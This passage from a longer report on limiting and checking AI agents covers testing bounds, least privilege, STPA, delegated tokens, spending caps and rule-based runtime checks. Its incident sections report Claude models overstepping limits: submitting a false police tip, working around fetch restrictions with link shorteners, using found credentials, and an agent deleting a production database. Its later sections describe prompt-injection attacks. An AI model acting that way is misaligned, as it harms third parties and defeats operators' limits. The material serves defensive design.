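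At a failure rate of 0.3%, a queue of 400 tickets has about a 70% chance of containing at least one wrong refund. So even after 1,000 tickets without a failure, the shop can't rule out that most queues of this size will contain a mistake. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 tickets without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft software that should fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is more than 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate such a rate by running the software. They also did not accept the usual workaround, which is to have separate teams write several versions and compare the outputs. Multiplying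 the failure rates assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming that would also take an impossible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that for someone who starts with no particular view of the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. By this reasoning, after 1,000 clean tickets, the shop has about an even chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and about a 71% chance that the next 400 will be. Evidence such as the record of similar products can improve the odds, but they argued that it couldn't justify the confidence the strictest requirements demand.

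Ordinary testing is still useful, and neither paper implies otherwise. A refund agent doesn't need to be as reliable as flight controls. If a shop can tolerate one wrong refund in 300, a few days of testing can provide reasonable evidence that the agent meets that standard. But no realistic number of tests can establish that an agent will never do something rare and disastrous, such as deleting the order database.

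### Why a test may not match the work

These bounds assume that the shop draws its test tickets from the same pile as the real ones. A customer who wants to cheat the shop breaks this assumption, because he can try different wordings until one works and then reuse it. A failure that appears once in 10,000 honest tickets could appear in every ticket he sends.

Tests also tend to be short. Testing a model on a thousand tickets in separate runs does not show how it will handle ticket 300 of one long run, after several compactions. A model may also notice that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did. Developers test their models far more thoroughly than any shop could, but Anthropic's tests missed the behavior that led to the four break-ins it later investigated.

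The shop's results may not hold for a new model version, because they describe the old one. Behavior can differ greatly between versions. In Anthropic's simulated tasks, Mythos 5 often tried to cross a boundary, while Mythos 5.1 never did. The shop couldn't have known from the version number that this change was an improvement. Changing the harness can also affect behavior. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it affected how often agents asked questions.

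A shop that gets 400 tickets a day would need 75 days to collect 30,000, about as long as Anthropic took to go from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. It could replay old tickets instead, but then it would have to simulate the payment service. Even METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model. The technology managers in Murphy (2026), *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, are right to want new tests, but most companies could repeat only a small part of the old ones. Results from the previous version still count for something, since the two models usually have a lot in common, but how much they count is a matter of judgment.

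### What mathematics rules out

Testing can't provide certainty, but proof might. Writers who think AI is uncontrollable sometimes argue that mathematics rules out such proofs, citing well-known theorems about what programs can do. The theorems are correct, but they still allow proofs in many cases.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever refund more than 50 dollars. If we add a last line that refunds 51 dollars to a program that can't issue refunds, the new program makes this refund exactly when the original program finishes. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether the original program finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that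 no procedure can do this for all programs.

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. A reviewer can still prove properties of a particular program, and a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be correct whenever it gives a definite answer. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a single choice by a language model, which performs a fixed amount of calculation on a context of limited length. In principle, someone could try every possible context, and only the number of contexts makes this impractical. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them, that number is a 1 followed by 500,000 zeros. Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when the agent has a command line, because it can then write and run programs that nobody has reviewed.

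In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied how permissions can spread through a system, a question closer to an agent's authority. They represented the permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other resource. Commands can change the table, for instance by creating or sharing a file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that lacked it. They proved that no procedure can determine, for every such system, whether a right can leak, because a table with suitable commands can imitate any computer.

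The PocketOS agent gained authority in roughly this way when it read a file that held a powerful token. An agent that can create tokens, share folders or start other agents could keep changing the table. But the theorem doesn't imply that rights will leak, or that nobody can check a particular company's permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question can be answered when each command makes only one elementary change. If the agent can't change permissions at all, the answer is already in the table. The question also covers only which rights an agent can gain, not how it uses them. An agent permitted to read a customer's address and send e-mail can still send the address to the wrong person.

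Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is about software that monitors a running program and stops it before a forbidden step. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation occurs at a definite point in a single run. It can enforce "never refund the same item twice" by blocking the second refund. It can't enforce "every customer eventually gets an answer", because an answer could always come later. It also can't enforce "the e-mails reveal nothing about other customers", because checking this requires knowing what the agent would have written if the other customers' data had been different, and the monitor observes only one run.

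Operators can often get what they want by enforcing a stricter rule. In Schneider's example, the monitor forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. In the shop, this rule would keep customers' data out of later messages, but it would also block many harmless ones. A monitor that can change or delay actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce more rules than those Schneider considered.

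### Restricting the interface

Most of these difficulties come from asking about every program or every system, and a shop can avoid many of them by giving its agent a narrow interface. Suppose the refund tool accepts only an order number and the name of a damaged item. Its code looks up the price, rejects any item it has already refunded, and allows at most 50 dollars per refund and 400 refunds a day. A programmer can prove from this code that the agent can't pay out more than 20,000 dollars a day through this tool. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds if the model misreads every ticket or the shop switches to a new version.

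Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this proof, because the proof concerns one short program. The agent can't change its own permissions, so its actions can't leak any rights. The tool can enforce the daily limit because a breach would happen at a definite moment.

But the proof doesn't cover whether the right customer gets the money. It also depends on the payment service working as documented, so hidden workflows like those in *World of Workflows* could invalidate it. The restriction also prevents the agent from refunding postage to a customer who deserves it. If the shop adds a command line, the agent may find other ways to reach the payment service, so the limit in the tool would no longer cap what it can spend.

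### What it means to lose control

The shop can be certain of its maximum loss and still treat many customers unfairly, so whether it is in control depends on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. These writers usually describe humans who can no longer constrain an AI system, whereas Chin and colleagues start from what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and to "reliably achieve those goals". For example, they point out that a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

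On this account, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. They also need a working control loop, which means they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Chin and colleagues add "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of a system's parts must also fit the goals of the whole.

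Control can fail at any of these points. The shop's sensing fails if the log contains only success messages, and its intervention fails if the order to stop arrives after the money has gone. A manager who can review 50 refunds a day can't supervise 400. An agent that tries to close as many tickets as possible may work against a shop that wants its customers to come back. If the shop has dismissed the clerks who used to issue refunds, it may also find it hard to stop using the agent.

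Control also comes in degrees, and one party can lose it while another keeps it. PocketOS kept control at a higher level after losing its database, because it could still decide what to do next and began to rebuild the bookings. The car rental firms lost control of their bookings even though they had never used the agent. No AI system had taken control of anything. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through disruption alone, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause such a loss.

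This definition is broader than an operator's ability to keep an agent's effects within limits and stop it in time. The breadth is useful because it draws attention to people like the rental firms' customers. But it means that an unreliable supplier can cause a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such situations "have existed for a long time". They don't say how reliable "reliably" has to be. Still, neither definition requires certainty, so control is possible despite the limits of testing and proof. Because of those limits, the operator has to decide which failures are tolerable, and how often.

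### Three responses

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user gives up to a system, the greater the risks to people, partly because errors cascade and misplaced trust makes the harm worse. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels, the model chooses between paths, then how to call a tool, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They oppose building systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and prefer semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control.

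The refund agent with its three tools is one level below the top, so Mitchell and colleagues would not rule it out. Coding agents are harder to classify. Codex writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of the scale, but limits on its files and network connections mean it may not meet their definition of full autonomy. They base their case on a review of products, surveys and earlier research, which doesn't include measurements of harm at each level. They also accept that some benefits increase with autonomy, and many businesses now want those benefits, which makes the proposal harder to follow than when they made it.

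Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that operators should let agents choose their own steps but limit what each agent is authorised to do, rather than rely on the model's alignment. Older access control relied on trusted code to determine what a program would request, whereas an agent chooses its requests after reading text that outsiders may have written. Wei and Xiong would therefore define an agent's authority by the effects it may have for one task, such as what it discloses and to whom, or how much money it spends. Software outside the model would enforce these limits regardless of the model's output. They consider making models harder to fool an insufficient defence against prompt injection, and want to ensure that nothing an agent reads can widen its authority.

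Like the proof about the refund tool, this kind of control can still hold after the model is changed. But Wei and Xiong's guarantees depend on assumptions, including that each tool's effects are described accurately, and the two have not measured how their approach works in deployment. Many operators also lack much simpler protections. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without checking who was calling.

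Anthropic relies more on the model. It uses outside limits too, but it wants to train Claude to behave well when those limits fail, because sooner or later someone will set one up wrongly. When that happened in the four security exercises, the outside companies depended largely on the model's own restraint. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic aims for both good values and support for human oversight, so that if training fails to instil one, the other may still prevent harm.

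Training can change this kind of behavior, as it did when Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 more practice with impossible tasks. But Anthropic can check the result only by testing, and one good outcome, such as the research model's decision to stop, proves little.

An operator can combine all three approaches. If an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and outside limits fail to block one attempt in 100, harm gets through in one task out of 100,000. This calculation again assumes that the failures are independent, which Butler and Finelli thought nobody could establish for separately written programs. Independence is doubtful here too, because an action that the model wrongly treats as allowed may well be one the operator forgot to forbid.

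## Limiting an agent's authority before it starts

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about the murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

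Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The police later found the false tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable.

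Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible because its job was to invent examples. But the tip was false regardless of intent, and the model couldn't have sent it without the ability to submit forms.

### Forbidding an action and preventing it

An operator can tell an agent not to do something, or remove its ability to do it. An instruction fails if it leaves something out, as in Philadelphia, or if the model doesn't follow it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works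 around a restriction instead of stopping.

In another case, Claude should have stopped before submitting forms on a government website, but it submitted them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) may describe the same case. In that article, a State Department official says that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form. The department processed none of them.

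Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company doesn't say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so readers can't work out how often Claude does such things.

Instructions still have some value. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an explicit instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples. An operator who can't tolerate failures like the other three needs a limit that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

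Such limits also block useful actions. A web browser that couldn't submit forms would have prevented the false tip, but it would also have blocked most search boxes. Anthropic went further after the incidents and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. This also suspended the tests that deliberately use the internet to see how Claude handles real-world tasks.

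Technical limits can have gaps too. The restrictions in Claude's tool for fetching web pages were set in software rather than in the instructions, but Claude got around them by using link-shortening services.

### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out several principles for protecting shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The best known is least privilege, which gives programs and users only the access they need for their work. A mistake can then do less damage, and an investigator has fewer programs to check.

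Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, applies to the police tip. A system should refuse everything that nobody has explicitly allowed, because errors in a list of permissions are easier to notice than errors in a list of prohibitions. If the shop forgets to let its agent read orders, the agent can't do its job and someone will soon complain, whereas everything seems to work when a prohibition is missing. Anthropic's instructions were a list of prohibitions, and nobody noticed the gap in them for ten weeks.

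A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds should start by giving the agent no permissions, then add only the ones it needs. The shop also has to work out what could go wrong with each permission it adds.

### Deriving the limits

Safety engineers in aviation and self-driving vehicles use a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The refund that ran twice on ticket 212 was such an accident, because the payment service, the network and the agent each behaved normally.

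*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages of hazard analysis. First, the analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. Second, the analyst maps who or what controls each process, which can include people, ordinary programs and agents. Third, the analyst looks for ways each action could be unsafe, and fourth, for scenarios that would cause those unsafe actions.

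For the shop, the losses might be paying money it doesn't owe, failing to pay a customer it owes, and revealing one customer's details to another. One hazard is a refund larger than the price of the damaged goods. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that an analyst can invert a hazard to get a constraint, which here is "no refund may exceed the price of the damaged goods". Other constraints specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if a refund does exceed the price, the shop must learn of it the same day.

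STPA asks four standard questions about each action. For the call that issues a refund, they might produce this:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example in the shop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does it when it shouldn't | It refunds a mug that arrived intact | Refund only damaged items |
| The agent doesn't do it when it should | A customer with a broken mug gets nothing | Pay every valid claim within five days |
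| The agent does it too early, too late or out of order | It pays again after a lost confirmation | Refund each item at most once |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It goes on using last month's policy | End the run when the policy changes |

A single refund doesn't continue over time, so the last row applies to the run as a whole.

The table also helps show which constraints the shop can enforce in advance. The refund tool can check its records and block a second refund for the same item. It can't verify whether a mug arrived broken, so the shop can only limit how much a wrong decision costs or have someone else check the claim.

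*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in an agent's tool use, then enforcing the resulting constraints with information-flow control, which restricts where data may go after a program has read it. In the shop, such a rule could keep one customer's address out of e-mails to another customer.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The analysis found that the tool could make a model call without logging it and could e-mail a report with unresolved errors, and each hazard led to a constraint. The second hazard is similar to the refund agent's problem, since an e-mail has an effect outside the system and nobody can take it back.

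These papers make a good case that STPA finds hazards people would otherwise miss, but a list of hazards isn't evidence of fewer accidents. The method also depends on which actions the analyst thinks to list. If an analyst at Anthropic had listed "submit a form", they would have had to ask when submitting one could do harm, and an obvious answer would have been when it goes to a real organisation that reads its forms. If the analyst had left that action out, the analysis would have had the same gap as the instructions.

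### A short list of tools with narrow arguments

The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold a tool. The refund agent can't delete the order database if none of its tools can do so. But this limit depends on the shop knowing what each tool does, and Wei and Xiong note that a tool's behavior can change while its name and arguments stay the same. After the shop has approved the refund tool, a supplier might update it so that it also sends the customer a voucher, and the shop's list of tools would look the same as before.

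One defence is to approve a particular version of a tool's definition. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ETDI, in which the provider signs each version and declares the permissions the tool requires. The shop can then detect that a definition has changed, but the signature doesn't prove that the definition describes the tool correctly.

The shop can also restrict the arguments a tool accepts, as with the refund tool that looks up the price itself. The e-mail tool could take a ticket number instead of an address and send the message to whoever opened the ticket.

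Without this kind of design, a restriction can be lost between parts of the software even when each part works correctly. In an example from Wei and Xiong, the rule is to send a particular summary to Alice. The agent receives a credential that allows it to send mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid, so no part checks that the summary goes to Alice.

Narrow arguments don't limit what an agent can write in free text. If the agent writes the body of the e-mail, it can promise a refund it has no power to issue, or mention another customer's order. Fixed templates would prevent most of this, but a customer with an unusual complaint would get a useless reply. The shop might reasonably accept more risk with e-mails than with refunds.

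### Separate test and production systems

An agent working in a test copy of a system needs credentials that don't work on the live system and, ideally, no network route to it. Labeling the test copy isn't enough, because the agent may be wrong about which system it is using, as the PocketOS agent apparently was.

The hard part seems to be configuring these limits correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a search of transcripts from recent internal evaluations of its pre-release models. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools (a sandbox is an enclosed environment that software shouldn't be able to leave), the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. A misconfiguration also left the internet connection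 open in the four security exercises that Anthropic later investigated, with much worse results.

An operator should therefore test the separation directly before the agent starts, for example by trying to reach the live system with the agent's credentials. Asking the agent or reading its instructions to find out whether it has internet access is a poor substitute.

A test system also has to resemble the real one closely enough to be useful. If the shop copies real orders into it, the agent can still disclose real addresses. Invented orders avoid this risk, but an agent that handles them well may fail on the unusual orders that real customers place.

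### The confused deputy

A program with its own credentials can be led to use them for someone who lacks the same access, a problem Norman Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, on a shared commercial system. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the company's billing records. Users could also ask the compiler to write debugging information to a file of their choice. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to change it.

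The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the user, and it could not distinguish whose authority it was using when it opened the file. Its permission and the user's request for debugging information were both legitimate, but the compiler caused damage by using the company's permission to carry out the user's request.

The refund agent is in the same position because it can read other people's orders and the customer can't. If a ticket quotes somebody else's order number and asks where the parcel went, the agent may look up the order and send the customer that person's address. Wei and Xiong point out that agents make the old problem worse because a model now generates the deputy's judgment. The compiler would have made the same mistake every time, and a programmer who understood it could fix it for good, but an agent may refuse a request one day and grant it the next.

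Hardy's answer was to attach authority to the request. For each ticket, the shop could give the agent a new credential that opens only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket. If the agent then tried to use another customer's order number, it would get an error, whether or not the model detected anything suspicious about the number.

### Credentials held by an intermediary

An agent can use a credential without holding it. An intermediary program can keep the credential, check that the agent's request falls within the agent's limits, add the credential and pass the request on. The agent receives only the result. According to Zhou and Zhang, a system called MiniScope works this way, with access that lasts for one session. In another system, SUDP, the custodian of the credentials runs an operation only if it matches the description the user approved.

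If an intermediary holds the credential, the agent can't leak it, because it never appears in the agent's context, but the agent can still misuse it. For example, if the intermediary accepts any refund under a set limit, an agent that has misunderstood a support ticket can still have it send the money.

The agent may also find a credential elsewhere. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens on the public websites of a local government and a state agency and used them to query the systems behind those sites. PocketOS's token was in an unrelated file. An intermediary can't protect systems whose credentials the agent gets elsewhere, so the shop also has to search the files its agent can read for credentials and restrict which outside addresses the agent can reach.

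Short lifetimes help with forgotten credentials, because an agent that finds a 15-minute token a month later can't use it. But an agent can still do damage before its token expires. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Expiry also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang mention messages that are still in a queue when someone withdraws approval for them, and Wei and Xiong note that revoking access to information doesn't recall what the agent has already sent.

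In the May 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers that Wei and Xiong cite, 40.55% exposed tools without authentication. The survey's researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to an account. Every one had at least one authentication flaw, and the total was 325. The work led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

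Some of the servers in that 40% may be harmless. One that gives out weather forecasts, for example, may not need to know who is asking. The 119 OAuth servers may not be typical, and the survey couldn't include servers inside company networks. Still, a shop can't assume that a server it finds online will enforce the limits in its agent's credential, and limiting one agent's token doesn't protect the data behind a server that performs operations for anyone who calls it.

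### Delegated access that can only shrink

When an agent passes work to another agent, it has to pass some access too. The simplest method is to share its own credential, but this gives the second agent all of the first agent's access. A better method lets each holder of a credential add restrictions that nobody can remove.

Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, achieve this with a one-way calculation. The shop's server creates a token and a signature that depends on a secret key. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction and calculate a new signature from the old one:

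new signature = HMAC(old signature, added restriction)

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The holder passes on the new signature and keeps the old one. When the server receives the token, it repeats the calculation from its secret key and rejects the request if the signature is wrong or the request violates any restriction. The refund agent could start with a token for refunds of up to £100, add "damage claims only" and pass it to a second agent. The second agent could narrow it to ticket 212, but it couldn't remove the £100 limit, even if a customer's message persuaded it to try.

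This method is strong because it doesn't require trust in either agent, but somebody has to choose the restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that select permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task, and this choice may depend on a model. If the model delegates too much authority, the signature will protect a limit that is too broad.

Limiting each agent's access also doesn't stop several agents from together doing more than the operator intended. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two things. If the refund agent copies a token with a £5,000 budget to three helpers, the shop can lose £15,000 even though each helper stays within its limit. The helpers need to share one budget, which a central program has to track.

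### Caps on spending and rate

To see what a budget protects, take a branch of the shop that sells in pounds, with a cap of £100 per refund and £5,000 in total for a queue of 400 tickets. The most it can lose through wrong refunds is the smaller of two amounts:

worst loss = min(total cap, number of refunds × cap per refund)
= min(£5,000, 400 × £100)
= £5,000

The agent could lose the full £5,000 by making 50 refunds of £100 to customers who were owed nothing. Without the total cap, the worst loss would be £40,000. The loss is limited to £5,000 only if the refund tool enforces both caps correctly and the agent has no other way to pay out money.

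But the caps still allow many wrong refunds. If mugs cost £18 and postage £5, a customer who ordered two and received one broken is owed £18. An agent that always refunds the whole order would pay £41, well below the £100 cap. It could do this 121 times before its budget ran out, overpaying by £2,783 in total. It could also pay the right amount to the wrong customer. And unless the tool also limits the total for each order, the agent could split a refund that exceeds £100 into smaller ones.

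The total cap can also cause harm. If all 400 customers had a valid claim for one £18 mug, the shop would owe them £7,200. Even an agent that made no mistakes would reach the cap after 277 refunds and leave 123 customers unpaid. A higher cap would fix this but increase the largest possible loss. And if the agent wastes the budget on the first 50 tickets, every honest customer later in the queue has to wait until someone notices.

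A cap can also fail when several requests arrive at once. Suppose the agent has spent £4,900 of a £5,000 cap and its helpers submit ten refunds of £100 at the same moment. If the tool checks each request before it has recorded any of the others, each check will show £100 remaining and the tool will approve all ten, bringing the total to £5,900. Wei and Xiong solve this by reserving the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt, so the first refund takes the last £100 and the tool rejects the other nine.

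A rate limit gives the shop more time to notice a problem. With at most 20 refunds an hour, the agent would need two and a half hours to lose £5,000, so someone who checks the account every hour could stop it before then. The limit is almost useless if nobody looks until the next morning. It also doesn't help when a single call does all the damage, as at PocketOS. If the £5,000 budget renews every day, the worst loss over a five-day week is £25,000.

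### Permissions for a plan nobody has chosen

Applying least privilege requires knowing what access a job needs. For an ordinary program, someone can find this out by reading the code. An agent chooses how to do the job after it starts, so the access it needs depends on a plan that doesn't exist when the operator grants that access.

Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that must write a report from approved records. It could process the records locally or send them to an outside service, but only the second plan requires permission to disclose them. Wei and Xiong add that an operator could grant exactly the permissions the second plan needs, and the agent would still have more authority than the task required. Least privilege therefore has to cover the choice of plan as well as the permissions for each step.

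The refund agent has the same kind of choice. It might decide whether a mug is broken by examining the customer's photograph itself or by sending the photograph to an image-analysis company. It may also need to explore before it settles on a plan. If a customer gives no order number, the agent can help her only if it can search her past orders, though most tickets require access to only one order.

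MiniScope selects permissions to cover the plan the agent proposes. This is better than giving every agent the same broad access, because an agent handling a ticket that needs only a lookup cannot make payments. But the result depends on how finely the service divides its permissions. If a payment company uses one permission for both issuing refunds and cancelling subscriptions, even the smallest set that covers a refund will also allow cancellations. MiniScope also starts from the available plans, so a wasteful plan can still give the agent excessive access.

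Another system, Conseca, derives an agent's limits only from material that the operator has marked as trusted. In the shop, that could include the returns policy but not the customers' tickets, so a customer couldn't widen the agent's access by asking for something in a ticket. The drawback is that the ticket is often the only description of what the job requires, so the agent may have to ask for more access halfway through. If every such request goes to the manager, she may start to approve them without reading them.

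Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests examine both what an agent does and what unauthorised effects it could still produce. An agent that handles 1,000 test tickets correctly may have been able to empty the account the whole time, and the shop would have no reason to notice this from the agent's behavior.

### Permissions that combine across agents

The shop might try to reduce the risk by dividing the work between two agents. An intake agent reads customers' messages and writes notes on their orders, but can't move money. A payout agent reads the notes and issues refunds, but never sees the messages. A reviewer who checked each agent's narrow permissions separately would probably approve both. Yet a customer who can influence the intake agent's notes may still be able to influence refunds, because the payout agent relies on those notes.

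Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege covers only what each identity can access, so it misses the authority an agent has when its permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence. Least autonomy accounts for this combined authority. An agent might also be a gatekeeper that cannot access sensitive data itself but can approve access for others.

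Parisel turns the idea into a calculation. The company's resources form a tree, with the company at the top, departments below it and individual systems below those. The distance between two resources is

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources in different departments have only the whole company in common, so *D* is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. Two in the same department, but with no smaller unit in common, have a *D* of 1 and a distance between 0.125 and 0.25. A pair that crosses departments therefore always ranks above a pair within one, however sensitive the second pair is.

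In this model, one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads or the two can communicate directly. For agents connected only by a shared resource, the analyst finds the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches a threshold the company has chosen, the analyst draws a link and counts the second agent's authority as part of the first agent's.

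Suppose order notes belong to customer service, and the payout agent also reads a payment ledger that belongs to finance and has a multiplier of 1.75. The distance is 1.75 × 0.5, or 0.875. With a threshold of 0.5, the intake agent counts as having the power to issue refunds, although nobody gave it that permission.

That result seems right, and reviewing the agents one at a time wouldn't have produced it. But Parisel stresses that a link measures risk in the configuration and isn't evidence that data or commands pass between the agents. The threshold is a policy choice, and a low one could link nearly all the agents in a small company. The calculation also doesn't account for what the agents can write in the places they share. The shop could replace the intake agent's free-text notes with an order number and an item from a fixed list. This would give a dishonest customer much less room to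 influence the payout agent, but the distance would still be 0.875.

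## Checking each action by rule while the agent works

Permissions that the shop sets in advance don't adjust to what the agent is doing. The refund agent needs permission to issue refunds all day, but whether a particular refund is acceptable depends on the order, the amount, what the agent has already paid and where it got the figures. The shop can check these things by putting a separate program between the model and its tools. The model proposes a call, the program checks it against a policy (a set of rules about which calls to allow), and the harness executes the call only if it passes.

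Rule checking works only if every tool call goes through the check. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checking system that can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers. The operator doesn't have to change the agent, but the proxy never checks the agent's built-in tools because calls to them don't pass through it. Developers can cover those tools too by adding the system to the agent's own code.

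The agent also mustn't be able to change the check. An agent with a command line on the same machine might edit the file that holds the rules. Tool suppliers can interfere too, because the model reads their tool descriptions. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps a separate list of reviewed tools for the checking program, so a misleading description can't change what the check allows, though it may still influence what the model proposes.

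Finally, the check needs accurate information about what each call does. A check based only on the tool's name and arguments will miss a hidden effect, such as a refund that also cancels a subscription. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that check actions closer to where they take effect. One intercepts the web requests a browser sends, and another confirms, when an operation runs, that it reaches the object the check approved.

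Jin and colleagues build the same separation between proposing and executing into their harness, Agentao, but say it gives no formal guarantee of safety. The design only provides a place to enforce rules, so its protection depends on the rules.

### Prompt injection

Most of these systems aim to stop prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The refund agent's context contains the manager's instruction, the returns policy and whatever customers have written. Labels mark which is which, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat them differently. A customer might write in a ticket that a manager has already approved a full refund, or ask the agent to include another customer's address in its reply. An agent that complies uses the shop's access on that customer's behalf, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

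Developers can train models to ignore such text or use filters to detect it. Both help, but neither guarantees protection. In tests by Li and colleagues with the model Qwen3-max, a filter called DataSentinel reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 9.2% on one benchmark. On another, where the attacker spreads the attack over many steps, 65.1% of attacks still succeeded. Rule-based checks limit what the model can do when it does follow the attacker.

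The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the material contains a planted instruction. It mainly measures the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Both matter because a check that blocked every action would stop every attack but also keep the agent from completing any task.

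### Rules about a single call

The simplest rules look at one call and its arguments. A Progent rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid the call, and sets conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow refunds of at most $50. When the agent proposes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and applies those that forbid before those that allow. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else and finish the task.

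*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to their son Bob, but the agent might know of another Bob, such as a new colleague. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm the transfer. Other possible responses are stopping the agent, running a different action, or having the model re-examine its plan.

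In tests of agents that write code, AgentSpec's rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions, and the check added only milliseconds. The rules also prevented every hazardous action in tests with robots and every traffic violation in tests with self-driving cars. However, the tests covered known hazards for which someone had written a suitable rule, and none measured prompt injection. The transfer rule also works only if the list of verified family members is correct.

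A rule that checks a single call is hard to write when the right value isn't known in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to whoever is named in a particular bill, and an attacker plants a message elsewhere with a different account number. The right and wrong payments use the same tool and amount, and nobody could have written the right recipient into a rule before the agent opened the bill. The rule has to specify where the recipient must come from, which in this case is the bill.

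### Rules about earlier calls

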